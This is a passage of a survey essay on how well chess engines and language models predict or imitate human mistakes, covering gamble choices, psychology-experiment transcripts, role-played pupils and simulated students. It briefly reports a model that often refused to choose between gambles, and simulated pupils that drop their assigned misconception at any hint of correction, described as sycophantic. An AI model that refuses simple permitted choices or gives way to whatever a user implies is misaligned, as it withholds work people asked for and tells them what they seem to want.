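Human data may not be the only remedy. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) reports that, in games with 73 participants, programs trained with varied artificial partners in many different kitchens coordinated better with people than programs trained by earlier methods. But a program can coordinate well by responding quickly to whatever its partner does, without foreseeing any mistakes.

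### What strength and data each contributed

Comparing Leela with Maia comes close to separating skill at chess from skill at predicting people. The programs use similar networks. Each version of Maia learned from 12 million human games, and that many games against itself are enough to take Leela from random moves to superhuman play. Training on human games made Maia much better than Leela at predicting people's moves, although Leela became a much stronger player by training on its own games.

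Carlson tested whether a chess engine's evaluations would improve a predictor trained on human games. Carlson's program, Matilda, takes the 16 moves that Maia-3 considers most likely, has Stockfish evaluate them, and adjusts their probabilities using what it has learned from human games. For players rated over 3000, among the best in the world, this raised accuracy from 60.1% to 66.1% in fast games. For players rated 2500 to 2600, it made almost no difference.

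Part of that improvement could have come from training on more games by elite players. Carlson therefore trained two versions on the same data, one with Stockfish's evaluations and one without, and scored each by the probability it assigned to the moves people played. The evaluations improved the score by 2.3% for players rated 2800 to 2900 and by 9.6% for players over 3000. The version without them was only about 0.5% better than Maia-3.

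The engine helped to predict only some moves. Matilda's score was 34.5% better than Maia-3's when players rated over 2800 chose the move that Stockfish preferred, but 3.8% worse when they chose a different move. In the board game Go, adding an engine's calculations similarly helped to predict professionals but made almost no difference for strong amateurs. So a strong engine seems to help most in predicting people who calculate well enough to find its moves. Carlson didn't test Stockfish's evaluations on chess players rated below 2500, so the evaluations might help to predict some weaker players' moves.

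Data about a particular player can improve predictions further. An earlier method of adapting Maia to one person needed about 5,000 of that person's games, which take around 1,000 hours to play. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) needed only 20 games in *Learning to Imitate with Less*. They first trained Maia-2 to imitate a varied set of players with long histories, then matched each new player to the most similar one and adjusted from there. Accuracy rose from 51.4% to 53.2%. The other players' games serve the same purpose as a teacher's catalogue of subtraction errors.

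Carlson found that learning about individuals helped most with the weakest players. It improved the prediction score by 1.4% for players rated 1000 to 1250 and by 0.3% for those rated 2250 to 2500. Carlson suggests that weaker players differ more from one another because they consider a wider range of moves reasonable.

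## Language models predicting people's choices

The chess program Maia predicts players' moves well because it learned from the moves people made, including their mistakes. A base model, which is a language model trained only to predict the next piece of text, learns similarly from human writing, so it should also learn to predict human errors. For example, if most forum posts about the bat-and-ball problem give the ball's price as 10 cents, a model that predicts the correct answer, 5 cents, will predict those posts badly, and training will push it towards 10.

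Written text isn't a fair sample of how people think. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* that books, news articles and blog posts are edited to remove mistakes. A writer whose first answer to the bat-and-ball problem is 10 cents may publish only the corrected answer. Developers also put most models through post-training, which rewards helpful or correct answers to turn a base model into an assistant. Post-training could make the model worse at predicting people, just as learning to win at chess doesn't teach a program how people play.

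A language model can make, predict or imitate a human error. It *makes* the error if it answers 10 cents itself. It *predicts* the error if it gives 5 cents as the correct answer and 10 cents as the answer most people will give. It *imitates* someone who makes the error if it answers 10 cents when told to reply as a person in a hurry. Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at the others.

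### Choices between gambles

Liu and colleagues asked five language models to predict which of two gambles people would choose. They compared the predictions with real choices on 9,831 problems, each answered by at least 15 people. A typical problem offers $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10. The expected value of a gamble is the sum of its prizes, each multiplied by its probability, so both options here have an expected value of $5.

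Suppose the prize rises to $12. The gamble is now worth 0.5 × $12 = $6, so anyone who maximises expected value will take it. But people tend to avoid risk when they have a moderate or large chance of winning, so many will still take the $5. If 60% of them do, a forecaster who treats everybody as a maximiser will predict that nobody does and be wrong by 60 percentage points, while one who guesses 50% will be wrong by 10.

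Taking the $5 isn't always an error, since a person who needs exactly $5 for the bus home has good reason to avoid the gamble. But Liu and colleagues told the models that people were trying to get as many dollars as possible, and expected value is a reasonable standard for that aim. People also depart from this standard in regular ways that a predictor could learn. They tend to avoid risk when a gain is likely and seek it when a gain is unlikely, as with lottery tickets, and both tendencies reverse for losses.

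The table shows the results when the models reasoned step by step before predicting.

| | Correlation with people's choices | Correlation with expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| People | – | 0.48 |

GPT-4o's predictions were much closer to expected value than Llama-3-70B's, but no closer to people's actual choices. Four of the five models still predicted those choices clearly better than expected value alone would have, so they had learned something about how people depart from expected value.

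Reasoning step by step raised the correlation between predictions and people's choices for all four models that Liu and colleagues tested both with and without it, but it also increased the average squared error for three of them. One likely reason for the larger error is that models that reasoned gave the same answer every time, which amounts to predicting that everyone will make the same choice. The results were similar when Liu and colleagues told the models to make the choices themselves. When they asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys, its predictions were less rational and came closer to what people had chosen.

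The models' assumption that people are rational may come from people. Liu and colleagues also gave the models 47 choices that someone had made between sets of sweets, and asked which choices showed the strongest liking for a particular sweet. Someone who takes one sweet when they could have had two others, for example, probably likes it a lot. GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with people's ranking, and both rankings were close to the one that follows from assuming that the chooser is rational.

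Liu and colleagues did not compare the models' predictions about gambles with people's predictions about each other. They cite a 2006 study by Faro and Rottenstreich, which found that people expect others to be closer to neutral about risk than those others really are. The models may therefore have learned this mistake.

All five models are now old, and more recent evidence concerns how models themselves gamble. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, offered models a 50% chance of 20 tokens and looked for the guaranteed amount that each model valued equally. For OpenAI's full-sized models, that amount rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6, which the researchers count as perfectly neutral about risk. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was more cautious, and Claude Opus 5.5 was even more cautious and often refused to choose.

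GPT-5.6 therefore no longer shows the human tendency to undervalue such a gamble. This doesn't show how well it predicts people's choices, because a model that always maximises expected value could still predict that most people don't. But anyone who used GPT-5.6's choices in place of people's would get the wrong answer.

### Psych-201 and the effect of post-training

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested language models on a much wider range of behaviour. They assembled Psych-201, a collection of written transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments, with 208,021 participants and about 26 million responses. The experiments include gambles, economic games, memory tests, logic problems and judgments about language.

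Each transcript contains one participant's whole session. In the sample that Binz and colleagues print, the participant has to press one key for real English words and another for invented ones. The participant correctly rejects "bunkpunk" and accepts "bloodshed", but also rejects the real word "seaplane", a mistake that a model has to predict to score well.

The score depends on the probability $p$ that the model gave to each response before seeing it. Binz and colleagues average

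$$-\ln p$$

over all the responses, so lower scores are better. A model that gave "seaplane" an 80% chance of rejection would score 0.22 on that response. One that gave it 50% would score 0.69, and one that was 90% sure the participant would get it right would score 2.30. A model therefore pays heavily for being confident that people won't make mistakes.

Binz and colleagues compared base models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families with their post-trained versions. They report the differences as Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. Post-training made predictions worse by an average of 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for models trained to reason, and 0.07 for models trained to handle images. These averages are all below 0.2, which by convention counts as a small effect, but the base model predicted better in almost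 every direct comparison.

Post-training may make models overconfident in the same predictions, but that can't be the whole explanation. If it were, a post-trained model's top prediction would match the participant's response as often as its base model's does. Binz and colleagues checked this on experiments with a fixed set of possible responses and found that post-trained models' top predictions matched less often.

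Base models from the Qwen family got better at predicting people with each generation, but post-training also worsened their predictions by a larger amount each time. For models trained to follow instructions, the loss was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Newer assistants may still predict people at least as well as older ones did, because they start from better base models.

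Getting better at predicting text in general therefore seems to help a model predict people, but training it to give better answers makes it worse at this. Chess programs showed the same pattern.

These scores cover all behaviour, however, not just errors. Many of the responses have no right answer, such as the first word that comes to mind after reading another. Unlike the Maia researchers, who grouped moves by quality, Binz and colleagues did not score mistakes separately. The best clue about errors is how the effect varies between types of experiment. According to The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior*, it averaged 0.18 for experiments on language, 0.12 for reasoning and 0.06 for economic games. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models pick up the shortcuts and biases in human reasoning, and that training for correct answers then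 overwrites them.

Binz and colleagues added details about the participant, such as age, gender, nationality, education and psychiatric diagnoses, to the start of the transcript, but this hardly improved the model's predictions. The effect ranged from −0.02 to 0.02, and stayed negligible even in experiments on development, where age is known to matter. One reason may be that the transcript already includes the participant's earlier responses, which can be more informative. For example, a participant's rejection of "seaplane" is better evidence of their vocabulary than their nationality is.

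### When post-training helps

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, found an exception. They compared 120 base models with their post-trained versions on 10,050 decisions that people had made in multi-round games. The base model predicted people's decisions better in 213 of 235 comparisons. In one of these games, a seller who profits from every sale tells a buyer about the quality of a product, and the buyer decides whether to trust the seller. Over 20 rounds, the buyer can learn how honest the seller has been.

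Post-trained models did better when there was no history to take into account. Their advantage was about 4 to 1 on games played once and about 2 to 1 on choices between lotteries. They also led on the first round of the longer games. Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training pushes predictions towards what people ought to do. This improves predictions when people behave roughly as theory recommends, and worsens them when people retaliate, return favours or hold grudges.

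The lottery result is compatible with Liu and colleagues' finding that post-trained models expect too much rationality in such choices. They did not test base models, and a forecast that overestimates people's rationality can still be better than one that gives too little weight to what the gambles are worth.

Shapira and colleagues' result is harder to reconcile with that of Binz and colleagues, who found that post-training made models' predictions at least somewhat worse in every type of experiment, including risky choices. The two teams measured different things. Shapira and colleagues correlated each model's predictions with the share of people who chose each lottery, while Binz and colleagues scored predictions of individual responses and gave the models everything the participant had done so far. Base models may mainly be better at picking up a particular person's habits from that record.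 This would fit both sets of results, but neither team tested it directly.

When Shapira and colleagues told the models to predict what a human would do, base models still beat post-trained models in 105 of 108 comparisons on two of the longer games. They won by similar margins when the instructions described the player as naive, selfish or emotional. So the post-trained models didn't do worse just because they thought the task was to play the games well.

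### The dispute over Centaur

Some further training does make language models better at predicting people. Researchers trained Centaur, a language model, on human responses from Psych-101, the predecessor of Psych-201. When Binz and colleagues tested it on experiments that its training had not included, its predictions improved by an average of 0.28. That is about twice the size of the harm from training models to reason, although the estimate is fairly uncertain (standard error 0.10). The effect of further training apparently depends on what it rewards.

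Centaur's critics accept that it predicts behaviour but deny that it explains how people think. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, because it offers no mechanism for how people make decisions. The paper adds that Centaur could probably model any data with some statistical regularity, even if the data didn't come from people.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) makes the objection more specific with an experiment called the two-step task. In a common version, a player chooses a red or a blue spaceship and then looks for treasure on the planet where it lands. Each ship usually flies to its own planet but sometimes to the other. Suppose the red ship lands on the blue ship's planet and the player finds treasure there. A player who plans ahead will take the blue ship next time, because it is more likely to return to that planet, while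 a player who repeats what worked will take the red ship again.

Some people mostly plan, some mostly repeat what worked, and others do a bit of both. Centaur reproduces this spread, including how often people use the worse strategy. But according to the critique, it has no explicit mechanism for working out where each ship is likely to lead.

The critics seem right that accurate prediction isn't enough for an explanation, as with the forecaster who relied on a pupil's old exercise books. But that doesn't count against using Centaur as a forecaster, and its success on new experiments suggests that it learned more than a list of old answers. Centaur is good evidence that a machine can learn to predict and reproduce human behaviour, but poor evidence that a machine can explain people's errors.

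### An error that GPT-5 does not make

The harder version of the Sally and Anne test, in which a violin moves between four containers, allows a clearer comparison between making an error and predicting it. Adults who know where the violin is tend to overestimate how likely its owner is to look there, an error called the curse of knowledge. Nutchanon Yongsatianchot gave the test to several OpenAI models and reported the results in *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026), a collection of workshop papers. GPT-5 did not show this error. It gave a probability of about 100% that the owner would first look where she had left the violin, whatever it was told about the true location.

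Yongsatianchot then asked the models to predict people's average answer. People had given the original container a probability of 59% to 71%, depending on the version of the story. GPT-5 predicted 80% to 85%. It correctly predicted that people would give a lower probability than it had, but it predicted only about half of the difference.

GPT-5's written reasoning suggests that this happened because it relied on remembered results from a similar but easier test. Around half of its explanations cited research in which 80% to 90% of people choose the original container, but those studies usually had only two containers. Between 15% and 21% of the explanations mentioned the right cause, that people's own knowledge might affect their answers, while 30% to 36% instead suggested that the owner might confuse the container with its position.

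GPT-5's forecast may be somewhat better than it looks, because the human figures come from the original study, which probably overstated the bias.

Two weaker models made many errors, but not the curse-of-knowledge error that people make. GPT-4o mini gave the original container a probability of only 12% to 35%, apparently because it answered where the violin might be instead of where the owner would look. GPT-4o did better when it was told where the violin was than when it wasn't, the reverse of the human pattern. A model that makes mistakes on a test may still be a poor model of people who make mistakes on it.

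### Playing someone who knows less

A model can fail to imitate someone even when it knows exactly what knowledge that person lacks. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, Zhang (2026) had models play characters who couldn't hear or understand something. In one scene, two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in the warehouse, and a friend asks a character who knows no Spanish what they said. The model can read the Spanish, but it should answer in character that it has no idea.

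Zhang wrote two versions of each scene, with a different object and place in each, to allow for lucky guesses. The score is the percentage of replies that mention a detail from the right version minus the percentage that mention one from the other version, so a model that guessed would score about zero.

Eleven open-weight models averaged 67 when the character didn't know the language and 72 when the character couldn't hear. But when Zhang asked them separately whether the character could understand the speech, ten of the eleven answered correctly at least 87% of the time. One model had its character complain of not understanding a word, then mention the parking lot anyway.

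This problem was sometimes worse in larger models. In the Qwen3.5 family, the score for speech in an unknown language rose from 14 for the smallest model to 83 for one about eleven times larger. The smallest model may have scored lower because it was less able to use the Spanish text, and so had less information to reveal.

The strongest recent models mostly avoided the problem. GPT-6 Sol never scored above 1 in the main tests and Claude Opus 5.5 never above 5.4, although both passed on nearly everything their characters were allowed to know. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 26 when the character didn't know the language, but only 3 when it reasoned for longer. But good behaviour could depend on details of the instructions. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 0 to 21 when Zhang changed the format of the scene and the description of the character.

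Zhang reliably fixed this by removing anything the character couldn't perceive from what the model reads. The method works when the character lacks a fact, such as the mechanics' conversation. A skill is much harder to remove, because a model that can do algebra keeps that ability in every character it plays.

### Whether machines make human mistakes

If language models made the same mistakes as people, they could predict human errors by using their own reasoning to simulate people's. Some evidence suggests that the errors of better models look more human. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (Richardson, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 models on 383 logic problems designed to provoke a particular kind of fallacy.

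Their paper illustrates the fallacy with a card game. The premises are that either Mary has an ace and some other player has a king, or John has a queen and some other player has a jack, and that Sally has a king. When asked in an earlier experiment whether it follows that Mary has an ace, about 60% of people said yes. It doesn't follow, because John might have a queen and another player a jack while Sally also has a king. According to the theory behind the study, people treat the first premise as a question with two possible answers. Sally's king seems to match the first answer, so they drop the second too soon.

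More capable models, as ranked by users in blind comparisons, did not solve more of these problems. But a larger share of their wrong answers were ones the theory predicts people would give, though the correlation was modest (0.36). Swapping the order of the statements also reduced fallacies for many models, as it does for people. However, Richardson and colleagues compared the models with a theory of human reasoning and did not give the 383 problems to people. The models included GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7, and newer ones may behave differently.

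*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) uses real human errors on puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). In each puzzle, a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a hidden rule, and the solver has to apply it to a new grid. The data cover more than 1,700 people.

Their method extends the idea behind BUGGY, the program that replaced correct steps in subtraction with faulty ones.

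1. Write the correct rule for a puzzle as a short computer program.
2. Show a language model the program and a person's wrong answer, and ask it for small changes that might produce that answer.
3. Run each changed program, and keep it only if it gives exactly the same wrong answer.

LeGris and colleagues found programs that reproduce about half of the human errors they analysed. In one puzzle, the solver should colour the least common shape red and the others blue. Many people instead coloured the rightmost shape red, a rule that fits the first two examples but not the third. The faulty programs were usually simpler than the correct ones, and those that fitted only some of the examples most often fitted the ones shown first. The researchers suggest that people settle on a rule that seems good enough and stop checking.

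A language model can therefore help explain human errors, but in this study it was given each wrong answer before suggesting a cause, which is easier than predicting the answer. Often more than one program fitted, so the method can't always identify which rule a person used.

LeGris and colleagues applied the same method to the errors of two language models, one of which they ran at three levels of reasoning effort. The models also tended to find rules that were too simple, especially when they reasoned less. The researchers then trained classifiers to tell human errors from machine errors. Given one of each, a classifier that guessed would pick out the machine's error 50% of the time. The trained classifiers did so 68% to 77% of the time for the two set-ups that solved fewer puzzles than people. For the two that solved more, the rate was only 57% to 63%, which was not reliably better than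 guessing. The more accurate set-ups also made fewer errors for the classifiers to learn from, which may explain some of the difference.

Yet people and models found different puzzles hard. Across puzzles, people's success rates had a correlation of only 0.30 to 0.34 with the models' success rates, while the models had correlations of 0.49 to 0.82 with one another. A model that used its own failures to predict where people fail would often pick the wrong puzzles, even if it could predict what kind of mistake they would make.

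## Language models asked to answer like weaker pupils

Test companies usually try out a new question on hundreds of pupils before using it, to find out how hard it is. Trainee teachers also need pupils to practise on. A language model could stand in for a child for both purposes, but only if it gave a child's wrong answers as well as the right ones. The usual method is persona prompting, or telling a model to answer as a described person would.

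### A reading test for ten-year-olds

Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, used almost 72,000 answers from 2,359 Norwegian pupils aged 8 to 11 to true-or-false, multiple-choice and tick-box questions about texts they had read. They split the classes into two halves, whose scores averaged 68.7% and 66.1%. They then asked six language models to answer the first half's questions as a typical Norwegian 10- or 11-year-old would, and told the models that such a pupil may not always be right.

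The models averaged between 95.6% and 98.5%. GPT-5.4 scored higher than GPT-4o mini, and Gemini 3.7 Flash higher than Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so in both families the stronger model's scores were further from the pupils'. Instructions in Norwegian made hardly any difference. The pupils' individual scores varied widely, while the models' scores clustered near 100%. Random guessing matched the spread of the pupils' scores better than any model did, although it averaged only 37.8%.

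Random guessing predicted which questions pupils found hard better than the models did. Its success rates correlated at 0.41 with the pupils', compared with 0.24 to 0.33 for the models. The format of the questions probably explains this. A guesser gets half of the true-or-false questions right but seldom ticks exactly the right boxes on the tick-box questions, which pupils also found hardest.

The instructions asked for a typical pupil's answers, which may partly explain the near-perfect scores. Always giving the most likely answer produces too few mistakes, as with the boy who gets seven sums in ten right. But a model that did this would still miss the questions most pupils miss, including many of the tick-box questions. The six models scored too high to have missed many of those questions.

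### Limiting what the model can remember

Balog and Bakken's remedy is to take information away from the model instead of relying on it to pretend to be a weaker pupil. They started from the finding that children can hold only a few pieces of information in mind while reading.

1. The model reads the text and writes down at most four facts from it, before seeing any questions.
2. The program removes the text.
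3. The model answers each question as a 10- or 11-year-old would, using only those facts.

In a second version, the model sees the question first and picks out at most two facts that seem relevant, like a pupil scanning the page for an answer. Suppose a text mentions that a ferry leaves at nine, that Nora's bus leaves at half past eight, and that the bus takes an hour. A model that keeps only two of these facts can't work out that she will miss the ferry.

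The table compares these versions with simpler methods for two of the models. The gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the model's score and the pupils' average. The correlation measures how well the model's success rates on the questions matched the pupils'.

| Method | Llama 3.3 70B: gap | Llama 3.3 70B: correlation | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite: gap | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite: correlation |
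|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary role-play | 27.9 | 0.24 | 28.5 | 0.29 |
| Role-play as a pupil who gets about two thirds right | 27.7 | 0.22 | 7.3 | 0.34 |
| Ordinary role-play, with random errors added | 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.1 | 0.27 |
| Four facts from the whole text | 3.7 | 0.30 | 3.1 | 0.30 |
| Two facts for each question | 23.8 | 0.46 | 23.8 | 0.45 |

The four-fact version brought all six models within 13 points of the pupils' average. It worked about as well when the program kept four facts at random from a list of twelve, so the number of facts seems to matter more than which ones it kept.

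However, lowering a model's average is easy. Random errors brought it almost exactly to the pupils' average and matched the spread of their scores nearly as well as the four-fact version did. The memory limit was only slightly better than random errors at making the model miss the questions that pupils miss, and the four-fact version still did worse on this measure than random guessing. The two-fact version did better than guessing for four of the six models, but it left these two scoring nearly 24 points too high. Balog and Bakken accept that they haven't reproduced how a child reads. A capable model picks out the facts and records them accurately, whereas a child might remember an irrelevant detail or get a fact wrong.

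The second row of the table suggests that the request itself caused some of the original failure. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's results came much closer to the pupils' once the instructions stated how many questions to get right, while Llama's barely changed.

### The competence paradox

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, describe a "competence paradox" that arises when a model trained to be good at nearly everything has to behave like a learner who knows only part of a subject. They argue that a model can't "unknow" a method it has learned, so its knowledge will keep affecting its answers even when it plays a beginner.

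On their account, a good simulation has to meet three requirements. A model playing the girl who takes the smaller digit from the larger should make that mistake in every sum that requires borrowing, such as writing 26 for 52 − 38. Its explanations should fit that mistake throughout a long conversation. It should also get 58 − 32 right, because that sum needs no borrowing.

The inability to forget what one knows can't be the whole explanation, because teachers can't forget either. A trainee teacher playing BUGGY can subtract correctly and still answer as the pupil would once she has found the pupil's faulty rule. Likewise, the chess network Maia-2 still detects threats while it predicts a beginner's blunders. Both have specific information about the errors, which an instruction to act like a weak pupil doesn't provide.

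Yuan and colleagues want anyone who builds a simulated pupil to state what the pupil knows, what causes its errors, and how its knowledge changes with teaching. An earlier study by MacNeil and colleagues suggests that such information helps. GPT-4 didn't produce a realistic mix of programming errors by itself, but it could when the researchers described the common errors and how often students make them.

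### When the misconception slips

Models don't always keep to the description of a pupil, even when it is detailed. In *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026) studied conversations in which teachers practised on simulated pupils. Each model had a profile listing what its pupil knew and misunderstood. When a model shows more ability than its profile allows, they call it "competence leakage". For example, a model playing the girl who can't borrow might borrow correctly, or say that swapping the digits is a mistake.

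All 130 conversations examined contained at least one departure from the pupil's profile. Knowledge or methods that the pupil shouldn't have had accounted for 67% of the departures in a subtraction exercise, 55% in a science exercise and 37% in an addition exercise. Inappropriate self-awareness, such as a pupil noticing her own misconception, accounted for another 8% to 12%.

Xu and colleagues then took cases of leakage from the subtraction and science exercises and re-asked five model set-ups the teacher's question in four ways. The table shows how often GPT-5.3-chat, the model from the original conversations, broke its profile again.

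| How the model received the question | Subtraction | Science |
|---|---|---|
| By itself | 61.7% | 21.6% |
| With the earlier conversation in its instructions | 90.0% | 47.1% |
| After a replay of the earlier conversation | 88.3% | 37.3% |
| After a new conversation with much the same teacher's questions | 70.0% | 33.3% |

These rates are high partly because Xu and colleagues chose moments when this model had already failed, so the rates don't show how often leakage happens in general. The comparison between the rows is more informative, because it suggests that a simulated pupil can pass a test of single questions and still break down in a lesson, perhaps because the model also tends to respond helpfully to the teacher.

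More capable models generally leaked less, the opposite of the pattern in the reading test. This may be because Xu and colleagues' profiles stated the misconception, and stronger models are better at following detailed instructions. Balog and Bakken's instructions gave only an age and a school year, so the models had to work out the errors themselves. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.5 leaked slightly less on single questions but more in conversations. Other models judged most of the replies, though, and people who checked a sample agreed with them only 81% of the time, so small differences may be unreliable.

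A simulated pupil should also give up a misconception only for a good reason. Max never borrows, so he had no reason to change his answer when his teacher corrected his borrowing. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) reports that, in tests, seven models tended to take any hint of correction as a cue to drop the misconception and solve the problem properly. Further training made them more selective.

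### Mistakes that are too tidy

A simulated learner can give a wrong answer without reasoning like a beginner. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (Borchers, Vie and Azevedo, 2026) used recordings of ten university students thinking aloud as they solved chemistry problems. At 630 points in these recordings, GPT-4.1 had to produce a novice's next remark. One student had said only "Two atoms", and GPT-4.1 continued with a step-by-step reconstruction of the whole problem.

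GPT-4.1's remarks were much longer than the students' and followed more closely from what came before. When Borchers and colleagues also gave the model the problem, the student's previous entries and the tutoring program's feedback, its remarks became slightly more similar to the students' in meaning, but the gap in coherence doubled. The extra information apparently helped the model solve the problem, which the students were still struggling to do. Borchers and colleagues suggest that models learn this style from textbooks and other polished solutions, which leave out hesitation and false starts.

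Keramati, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models*, found a similar tidiness in computer programs. They asked five models to write Java programs with exactly one logical error, and compared these programs with about 74,000 faulty ones by students on the same 37 exercises. They counted the changes needed to turn the structure of a model's program into that of the most similar student program.

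Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok Code Fast 1 did best, averaging about 16 changes. GPT-5 needed 81 to 101, depending on the instructions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro needed 57 to 87. The imitations also differed more from the students' programs on exercises that students had struggled with more. Some of this increase may be due to program length, since harder exercises may need longer programs, which leave room for more differences.

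Keramati and colleagues also mixed Claude Sonnet 4's programs with real ones and had annotators judge who wrote them. The annotators attributed 84% of Claude's programs to students, but the paper doesn't report how often they said the same of real students' programs, so the figure has no baseline. They also rated Claude's errors as more plausible than the real ones, at an average of 4.27 out of 5 against 3.78. Two thirds of Claude's errors were standard faults, such as a wrong condition or a loop that ran once too often, compared with 37% of the students'. Real programs more often contained several mistakes or took the wrong approach. Claude had been told to include exactly one error, which ruled out some of these failures, so the result doesn't show that it couldn't have produced them.

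### Training a model to make mistakes

Another approach is to train models on errors. In *PS²*, Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026) did this without real pupils' answers. They had GPT-4o write wrong solutions that showed either a misunderstood concept or a badly executed step, and trained a small Llama model on them. They then blended this weak model with a stronger one.

Before choosing a word, a language model gives each possible next word a score $z$. The blend is

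$$z = (1-p)\,z_{\text{weak}} + p\,z_{\text{strong}},$$

where $p$ sets the ability of the simulated pupil. Suppose that for 52 − 38 the strong model scores 14 four points above 26, and the weak model scores 26 two points above 14. If these are the only two options, the strong model gives the right answer 98% of the time and the weak one 12%. With $p$ at 0.5, the blend puts 14 ahead by one point and gives it 73% of the time. With $p$ at 0.25, it gives 14 only 38% of the time.

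On a set of mathematics questions, the difficulty estimated from such simulated pupils had a correlation of 0.44 to 0.45 with the real difficulty, compared with 0.36 to 0.38 for ordinary role-play. Role-play did better in one test on science questions. Adding random noise to the strong model also produced many errors, but its answers were less similar to students' answers than the blend's were by two of three measures. It was less clear that the invented errors helped, because a blend with a small model that had not trained on them did better by one measure of similarity and worse by the other two.

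A simulator can use records of real learners to imitate one person. *StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model on many learners' records, then on one learner's own, and compared it with GPT-5.4 given that learner's profile in its prompt.

| | Small model before training | GPT-5.4 | Small model after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess: same move as the player | – | 23.2% | 51.5% |
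| English essays: match with the learner's errors | 51.3% | 51.4% | 56.2% |
| Mathematics: same answer as the student | 49.2% | 61.2% | 63.8% |

In chess, the trained simulator also beat the standard Maia-2, which matched 45.4% of moves without using the player's past games. In mathematics, it led GPT-5.4 by about 26 of 990 answers, so chance could explain much of the lead. Still, training on records of learners raised the small model from well below GPT-5.4 to at least its level at imitating a particular learner, despite GPT-5.4's much greater general ability.

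Yang and colleagues also measured how often a simulator moved to the correct answer after a tutor's explanation. In mathematics, their simulator did so 92% of the time, compared with 71% for GPT-5.4. Real students often stay confused after an explanation, but a simulator that always understood would score 100% on this measure. A high score is useful for training an AI tutor, as Yang and colleagues intended, but it is weak evidence that the simulator learns as the student does.

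### Predicting difficulty without acting it out

A model that can't imitate a weak pupil might still understand the pupil's errors. Asking it to predict those errors can test this. For example, GPT-5 predicted a bias about the moved violin that did not appear in its own answers.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, tried both approaches with 21 models, using questions from American medical exams, English reading tests and the SAT, a US college admission test. When they told the models to answer as weak students, accuracy typically changed by less than one percentage point. GPT-5's score on SAT mathematics fell from 92.4% to 91.4%, and GPT-4.1's score on SAT reading and writing rose from 88.8% to 91.5%. Their instructions deliberately included little about what a weak student is like.

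Li and colleagues also showed the models each question with its answer and asked how hard students would find it. The models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.28 with the real difficulty. This correlation is weak, but it shows that some models had information about students' difficulties that did not appear in their role-play. On the medical questions, GPT-5's ranking reached 0.36. A ranking based on how many of the 21 models failed each question reached only 0.13, because at least nine in ten of the models could solve most of the questions that students found hardest.

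Li and colleagues conclude that larger models don't reliably make better predictions, though their results seem to show that ability helps more than this suggests. The weakest model, Llama 2 7B, scored 0.04, and the larger model did better in each of the Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families. The advantage disappeared beyond a certain level, as GPT-4.1 scored 0.44 and the stronger GPT-5 only 0.34. GPT-5 rose to 0.47 when the researchers averaged its estimates over four sets of instructions, three of which described students of different abilities. The researchers attribute this gain to noise cancelling out, not to successful role-play.

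Another study found the opposite, that role-play worked better than direct questions. *Take Out Your Calculators* (Acquaye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used 631 mathematics questions from a national test of American pupils. Ten models estimated what percentage of pupils would solve each question, and their estimates had almost no correlation with the actual percentages (−0.14 to 0.14). GPT-4o did no better. The researchers then had each model play a class of 300 pupils at four levels of ability, and counted the correct answers. The correlations rose to between 0.40 and 0.78, and combining three of the better models raised them to between 0.75 and 0.82, depending on the school year.

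Models that were worse at mathematics tended to imitate the classes better. Gemma 2 27B solved 74% of the questions itself, and its simulated class reached a correlation of 0.78 for the oldest pupils. Qwen2.5 32B solved 93%, and its class reached 0.51. But being worse at mathematics didn't guarantee a better imitation, since Llama 3 8B solved 81% and never got above 0.44. Acquaye and colleagues suggest that a model can imitate pupils who struggle with a question only if it finds the question difficult too. If so, the weaker models succeeded because they resembled the pupils, much as simulation theorists would expect, and not because they understood them better.

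Researchers can also get answers that resemble those of pupils by choosing suitable models instead of asking one model to act like a weaker pupil. According to *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026), Park and colleagues used models of different sizes and backgrounds as examinees with different abilities. On questions from a database course, their difficulty estimates had a correlation of 0.35 with the difficulty for real students.

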